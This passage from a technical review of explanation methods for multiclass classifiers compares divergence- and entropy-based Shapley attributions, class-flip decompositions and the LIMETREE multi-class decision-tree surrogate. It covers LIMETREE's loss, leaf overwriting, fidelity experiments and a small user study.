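averaged with the Shapley weights, where $D$ is a distance or divergence. These contributions add up to the distance between the baseline and the final prediction. *Don't be fooled* (2023) also values a set of features by the KL divergence between the full prediction and the prediction from that set, and computes the Shapley values by weighted least squares.

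With the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P_N\|P_S)$, x1 gets −0.077 and x2 gets +0.735, which add up to 0.658. The negative sign means that, on average, x1 moves the prediction away from its final value. The number does not show that B gains, or that x1 favours A over C.

A feature can score zero even if it changes the prediction a lot. Suppose the final prediction is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and a feature changes an intermediate prediction from (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The feature moves 0.7 of the probability from B to C, but it scores zero because both predictions are equally far from the final one. Utkin and colleagues accept the zero if the aim is to explain the final distribution. If the aim is to explain the predicted class, they measure the distance to a distribution that gives that class a probability of 1. With the KL divergence from that distribution, the contribution is the change in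 the class's log-probability. The method then becomes one-versus-rest again, and x1 gets −0.179.

Their own implementation uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. This distance simplifies the calculations when limited training data make the probabilities uncertain and each attribution becomes an interval. But cumulative probabilities depend on the order of the classes, so reordering classes that have no natural order can change the explanation.

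Another summary is entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) discusses InfoSHAP, which attributes this uncertainty to the features. In the running example, the Shapley values for the entropy of the prediction are −0.096 for x1 and −0.562 for x2. So x1 makes the classifier more certain on average, even though it moves the classifier away from its final prediction. When x2 is absent, x1 makes the classifier more certain of B.

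### Flips from one class to another

Franceschi and colleagues keep the direction of a change without using log-ratios. They treat a prediction as a random draw from the classifier's probabilities and ask how often adding a feature would change the class drawn. For each draw, they add random noise to every class's raw score and choose the class with the highest total. They use the same noise with and without the feature, so a feature with no effect never changes the result.

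In the running example, x1 flips the class from A to B with probability 0.094, from C to B with probability 0.108 and from C to A with probability 0.028, averaged over the two orders. A therefore loses 0.094 and gains 0.028, a net change of −0.066. This is A's ordinary Shapley value, and Franceschi and colleagues prove that the net changes always match the Shapley values computed separately for each class. The flips also show where the probability came from, and readers can understand them without logarithms.

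They also show effects that cancel out in an average. If a feature flips the prediction from A to B in one order and from B to A in the other, its Shapley value and the length of its log-ratio arrow may both be zero. The total probability of a flip still shows that the feature matters. On the iris data, Franceschi and colleagues compared this total with a common measure of importance, the sum of a feature's absolute Shapley values over the three classes. The two rankings of the features differed for about 80% of the training examples, and in about a third of those cases they had different features at the top.

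The flips can be listed individually even when there are many classes. Franceschi and colleagues tested for gender stereotypes by comparing the occupations that language models predicted for sentences about men and women. With GPT-2, changing the subject from male to female flipped "pilot" to "nurse" with a probability of 0.29. With the larger GPT2-XL, the most probable flip was from "lawyer" to "nurse", at 0.07.

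However, the individual flips depend on an assumption about the noise. With three classes, different exact ways of generating the draws can give different values, although Franceschi and colleagues state that they all give the same ones. Suppose the draws use one random number between 0 and 1, with A, B and C occupying consecutive intervals. Every prediction has the same probabilities as before, and the net changes are the same, but x1 now flips A to B with probability 0.066 and C to B with probability 0.136, and it never flips C to A. The classifier's outputs therefore determine how much each class gains or loses, but not which class the probability came from.

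## One decision tree for all classes

For each class, a linear surrogate adds up one effect per feature, so it can't show that a feature matters only when another one is missing. A decision tree can, because it splits the altered copies on one feature at a time. In *LIMETREE*, Sokol and Flach explain several classes with a single tree. Each node predicts the probabilities of all the chosen classes, so every class shares the same splits. A foil tree separates only one rival class from the rest.

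In the running example, a tree with one split looks like this:

| Node | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four copies | 0.589 | 0.290 | 0.121 |
| x2 present | 0.888 | 0.081 | 0.031 |
| x2 absent | 0.289 | 0.499 | 0.212 |

Each entry averages the black box's probabilities over the copies in that node. Going from "x2 absent" to "x2 present" changes the three probabilities by +0.599, −0.418 and −0.181, which are x2's coefficients in the three linear surrogates. Splitting both nodes on x1 gives four leaves with one copy each, and the tree then reproduces the classifier exactly. The tree also shows x1's effect on p(B) separately with and without x2, while the linear surrogate gave only the average.

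In a shared tree, a node's averages can't add up to more than 1 and need rescaling, as Sokol and Flach warn they may. All the averages in a node use the same copies and weights, and on each copy the explained classes' probabilities add up to at most 1. If the analyst includes every class, the averages add up to exactly 1, and the changes at each split add up to zero. Separate trees for each class lose this property when they split on different features. If the analyst includes only some classes, rescaling would hide the probability that belongs to the others.

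### Growing the tree

For a set $C$ of two or more classes, Sokol and Flach measure fidelity with the joint loss

$$\mathcal L(f,g)=\frac{1}{\sum_i\pi_i}\sum_i\pi_i\;\frac12\sum_{c\in C}\bigl(f_c(z_i)-g_c(z_i')\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the proximity weight of copy $i$, and $f_c$ and $g_c$ are the black box's and the tree's probabilities for class $c$. The inner sum is largest when the black box and the tree give a probability of 1 to different classes, and it then equals 2. The factor of one half therefore keeps the loss between 0 and 1.

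The loss for a single class omits the factor used for several classes, so the two losses are not on the same scale. On a set of ImageNet photographs, for example, the average loss of LIME's linear surrogates falls from 0.037 for the top class to 0.024 for the top two, even though the surrogate for the first class is the same in both cases and the surrogate for the second adds its own errors.

The complexity penalty is either

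$$\Omega(g)=\frac{\text{depth}(g)}{d}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\Omega(g)=\frac{\text{width}(g)}{2^d},$$

where $d$ is the number of interpretable features, the depth is the number of splits on the longest path from the root to a leaf, and the width is the number of leaves. Sokol and Flach suggest depth if the reader will look at the tree itself or at its rules, and width or a mixture of the two for lopsided trees.

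An earlier preprint of *LIMETREE* describes the procedure. The analyst makes and weights the copies as in LIME, then fits a tree with one level of splits. If its loss is above her chosen target $\epsilon$, she fits a new tree with up to two levels, then three, and so on, until a tree meets the target. So in practice, $\epsilon$ determines the trade-off between fidelity and complexity.

Because the loss sums squared errors in probability, the classes whose probabilities vary most have the most influence on the splits. In the earlier example with features u and v, a tree with one split would use u for all three classes, and its prediction for C would hardly differ between the two leaves. Shared linear selection had the same weakness. A second level of splits would bring in v.

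### Overwriting the leaves

A leaf's average may be wrong for every copy in it. To correct this, Sokol and Flach take the copy in each leaf that has the fewest features removed, and replace the leaf's averages with the black box's probabilities for that copy. In the one-split tree above, the least-altered copy without x2 is (1, 0). The leaf's prediction changes from (0.289, 0.499, 0.212) to (0.245, 0.665, 0.090), which is what the black box predicts when only x2 is removed.

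They describe the result as full fidelity for explanations that come from the tree's structure, such as decision rules and counterfactuals ("without x2, the prediction would be B"). The guarantee is useful but covers only one copy per leaf. With eight features and two full levels of splits, each of the four leaves holds 64 copies, so the guarantee covers 4 of the 256 copies.

Overwriting cannot improve the fit across all the copies, because a leaf's average is the prediction with the smallest squared error. In the running example, overwriting raises the joint loss of the one-split tree from 0.012 to 0.023.

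The method can't overwrite the predictions of nodes above the leaves. Every node on the path where all features are present has the same least-altered copy, the original input, so overwriting would give these nodes identical predictions.

### Complete trees

A tree with $d$ full levels of splits has $2^d$ leaves, one for each possible copy. Each leaf then contains the black box's output for its copy, so the loss is zero for every class.

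This guarantee is only a weak argument for trees, because a complete tree is just a table of the black box's outputs, arranged for searching. A linear surrogate with one coefficient for every combination of features would also fit perfectly. The table also grows quickly. Eight features need 256 leaves, 20 need more than a million, and the 50 superpixels of a typical LIME explanation would need about 10¹⁵. Sokol and Flach reply that an explanation should have few features anyway, and that the analyst can merge superpixels into larger parts, such as the whole background.

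Both guarantees require each row of zeros and ones to stand for exactly one input. This is true of text, and of images if the colour that covers the removed segments is fixed, but not of tables. If the explained value is 7 and falls in the range −3 to 8, the values 9 and 500 both have the code 0, although the classifier may treat them very differently. A tree of any depth can only give an average over rows that share a code. The analyst can instead fit the tree to the original columns, which may give a close approximation but no guarantee.

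### The tennis-ball photograph

The main example in *LIMETREE* is the tennis-ball photograph, which is divided into eight segments. Segment 3 contains the dog's face and segment 8 contains the ball. The black box, Inception v3, gives "golden retriever" a probability of only 0.67% and "Labrador retriever" 0.04%.

In LIME's three lists, the ball strongly favours "tennis ball" and counts against both breeds, while the face favours both breeds. The lists show much less clearly what separates one breed from the other. Segment 1, which may show the long coat, counts for "golden retriever", and segment 2, which includes the ball's white stripe, counts against "Labrador retriever". Each list shows only four segments, so neither of these appears in the other breed's list, and a reader can't subtract one list from the other.

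Sokol and Flach first show a two-level tree whose root splits on the ball. "Tennis ball" is the most probable class whenever the ball is visible, especially if the neighbouring segment 7 is visible too. When the ball is hidden, the tree splits on the face. The two breeds are then almost equally probable, with the golden retriever slightly ahead if the face is visible and the Labrador slightly ahead if it is hidden.

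But when Sokol and Flach hid only the ball, the black box gave "golden retriever" 97%. The near-tie is an average over 64 copies with the ball hidden and the face visible, and 63 of those copies hide at least one more segment. The leaf's prediction is therefore badly wrong for the photograph with only the ball hidden. Overwriting would correct it, since that photograph is the least-altered copy in the leaf, but the leaf would then be wrong for many of the other 63.

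A complete tree with 256 leaves answers more specific questions:

| Visible segments | Black box's prediction |
|---|---|
| All except 8 | Golden retriever, 97% |
| All except 1 and 8 | Tennis ball, 94% |
| 3, 4, 5 and 6 | Labrador retriever, 98% |
| 1, 4, 5, 6 and 8 | Golden retriever, 54% |
| 7 and 8 | Tennis ball, 97% |
| 3 and 8 | Tennis ball, 92% |
| 1 and 8 | Tennis ball, 51% |

The second row is the best argument for using a tree instead of a linear surrogate. Once the ball is hidden, also hiding segment 1 raises "tennis ball" from at most 3% to 94%, perhaps because parts of the ball remain visible in the neighbouring segments. Yet segment 1 isn't in LIME's list for "tennis ball". A single coefficient can't describe an effect that depends so heavily on another segment, and the two-level tree doesn't capture it either.

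The first and third rows show that, with the ball already hidden, hiding segments 1, 2 and 7 changes the prediction from golden retriever to Labrador, both with high confidence. This agrees with LIME's lists for segments 1 and 2, and the leaves in between would show which of the three segments matters most. The tree gives exact predictions for particular combinations of segments, but the reader still has to work out a general rule for telling the breeds apart.

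### Importances without signs

A tree can also rank the features, usually by Gini importance, which adds up how much the splits on each feature reduce the loss. In the photograph, the ball ranks first, followed by segments 1, 3 and 6, which cover most of the dog. These numbers are never negative and apply to all three classes together, so they don't show whether a segment favours one breed or the other. Sokol and Flach acknowledge both limitations.

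For the complete tree in the running example, x2 accounts for 86% of the reduction in the joint loss and x1 for 14%. The ranking is sensible, but it doesn't show whether x1 counts for or against A. The shares also depend on the order of the splits. If the tree had split on x1 first, x1's share would have been 10%.

The analyst can recover signs by reporting how each class's probability changes at a split. In the running example, adding x1 lowers p(A) in both branches, so x1 counts against A. In a larger tree, a feature may appear in many branches with different signs. Reducing these to one number requires averaging, which brings back the main limitation of a linear coefficient.

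### Fidelity on five datasets

Sokol and Flach tested the trees on three image datasets and two tabular ones, explaining the three most probable classes for each input. They used 1,659 images from ImageNet and more than 9,600 each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all classified by pretrained networks. For the tabular data, they explained a logistic regression on Wine, which has 13 features, and a neural network on Forest Covertypes, which has 54. They used every possible copy of each image and sampled 10,000 rows around each tabular input.

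The only baseline was LIME without feature selection, which gives linear surrogates their best possible fit. The average joint losses for the three classes were:

| Dataset | Linear | Tree at two thirds of full depth | Overwritten tree | Complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.069 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |
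| Wine | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.580 | 0.008 |
| Forest Covertypes | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.351 | 0.007 |

The overwritten trees had three quarters of full depth for images and full depth for tables. At two thirds of full depth, the ordinary tree's loss was between a ninth and a third of the linear surrogates' loss. It was also lower for each of the three classes, so the tree did not fit the top class at the expense of the others. On ImageNet, for example, the loss for the third class was 0.0013 with the tree and 0.0063 with the linear surrogates.

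Overwriting works well for images and very badly for tabular data. A surrogate that always gave each of the three classes a probability of one third would have a joint loss of at most 0.333, and the overwritten trees had higher losses than that on both tabular datasets. Analysts should not overwrite leaves when the features are ranges of values.

The experiment shows that trees can fit better than linear models, but it doesn't measure the effect of explaining the classes together. Fitting the linear surrogates jointly would have given the same result, because the best linear fit for each class is also the best joint fit when the features and copies are the same. The tree therefore fits better because it can represent interactions between features.

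Comparing the joint tree with three separate trees of the same depth would show how much fidelity is lost by sharing. The best separate trees can't fit worse than a shared one, since each could copy its splits. Sharing provides consistency but may reduce fidelity. The joint softmax surrogate of Zhu and colleagues would have been another useful baseline.

### Depth and the number of coefficients

Sokol and Flach describe their tree as more faithful than LIME at two thirds of its complexity. They measure a tree's complexity as its depth divided by the maximum depth, and they treat a linear surrogate that uses every feature as 100% complex. These percentages aren't comparable, because each added feature gives a linear surrogate one more coefficient per class, while each added level can double a tree's number of leaves.

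With 12 features, a tree at two thirds of full depth has eight levels and can have 256 leaves. For three classes, those leaves contain 768 probabilities, whereas three linear surrogates have 39 numbers, including intercepts. Measured by width, the same tree is only 6% complex, because a complete tree would have 4,096 leaves. The paper's two penalties can therefore differ greatly for the same tree.

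In the running example, the one-split tree has six numbers and a joint loss of 0.012, the linear surrogates have nine numbers and a loss of 0.004, and the complete tree has twelve numbers and no loss. Here the tree fits better than the linear surrogates only when it copies the table. Real classifiers may have stronger interactions, but a fair test would compare surrogates with similar parameter counts.

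The result for Forest Covertypes needs particular caution. At two thirds of full depth, about 36 levels, the tree fits as well as a complete one. But it may have largely memorised the sample of only 10,000 rows, so its fidelity on new rows could be lower.

Depth is a reasonable measure if the reader follows only one path. In the 12-feature example, she would read at most eight conditions and three probabilities. Sokol and Flach also argue that a large tree doesn't lengthen counterfactuals or answers to "what if" questions, since software can search the tree and show only the result. That is true, but when the tree is complete, the software could find the same answers by searching the black box's stored outputs.

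Computing time is not a serious obstacle. Fitting one tree was faster than fitting LIME's separate surrogates when the tree's depth was at most about 20, and took about a quarter of a second longer at a depth of 40.

### A pilot study with eight people

Sokol and Flach also asked eight people to use both kinds of explanation. Six of them had a background in machine learning, and three knew something about explainability. Each explanation was for an image with three segments, each containing one object, such as a cat, a dog and a ball. It covered the two most relevant predictions for each object, for example "tabby" and "tiger cat" for the cat.

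The participants saw six LIME lists and one tree that covered all six classes, in random order and without the methods' names. For each method, they answered six questions about whether the presence of one object increased, decreased or did not change the model's confidence in another.

Participants answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree than with LIME, but all of them rated the tree difficult or very difficult to use and LIME easy or very easy. Sokol and Flach infer that the participants misinterpreted LIME's lists and were overconfident. They had asked the participants to answer similar questions by intuition beforehand. Those answers had little in common with the later ones, so the participants seem to have relied on the explanations.

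The study is too small to establish how large the advantage is. Eight people gave only 48 answers per method, so a difference of 25 percentage points would be 12 answers, and a relative increase of 25% would be fewer. The setting also suited the tree because, according to the earlier preprint of *LIMETREE*, the tree had three levels, enough to separate all eight combinations of three segments. Even this small tree was hard to read, and a complete tree for the tennis-ball photograph would have 32 times as many leaves. Sokol and Flach expect software to extract the explanations, but they have not tested whether people find the extracted explanations easier to use.

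### Later tests of tree surrogates

LIMEtree seems to have no published replications. The nearest successor is the method in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026). It fits an ordinary decision tree to the altered copies and converts it into a small neural network, which replaces each abrupt split with a gradual transition. Further training then adjusts the splits and leaves to match the black box more closely.

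Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared this neural tree with a linear surrogate and an ordinary tree on eight tabular datasets. The ordinary tree had a higher R² than the linear surrogate on six of them, including California Housing (0.89 against 0.30). The linear surrogate did much better on the other two, Diabetes (0.89 against 0.56) and Ames Housing (0.87 against 0.51). The neural tree had the highest R² on every dataset except Ames Housing, but it was less stable on some datasets. When the researchers repeated the explanations of handwritten digits with new random copies, the average similarity between runs was 0.82 for the neural tree, 0.96 for the ordinary tree and 0.98 for the linear surrogate.

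These tests show that the advantage of trees varies, though they don't cover joint explanations of several classes. On Wine, the ordinary tree's R² was 0.40, compared with 0.32 for the linear surrogate. Sokol and Flach found a much larger gain on the same data with a different black box and sampling method. An analyst choosing between the two kinds of surrogate should fit both and compare their fidelity on held-out copies.
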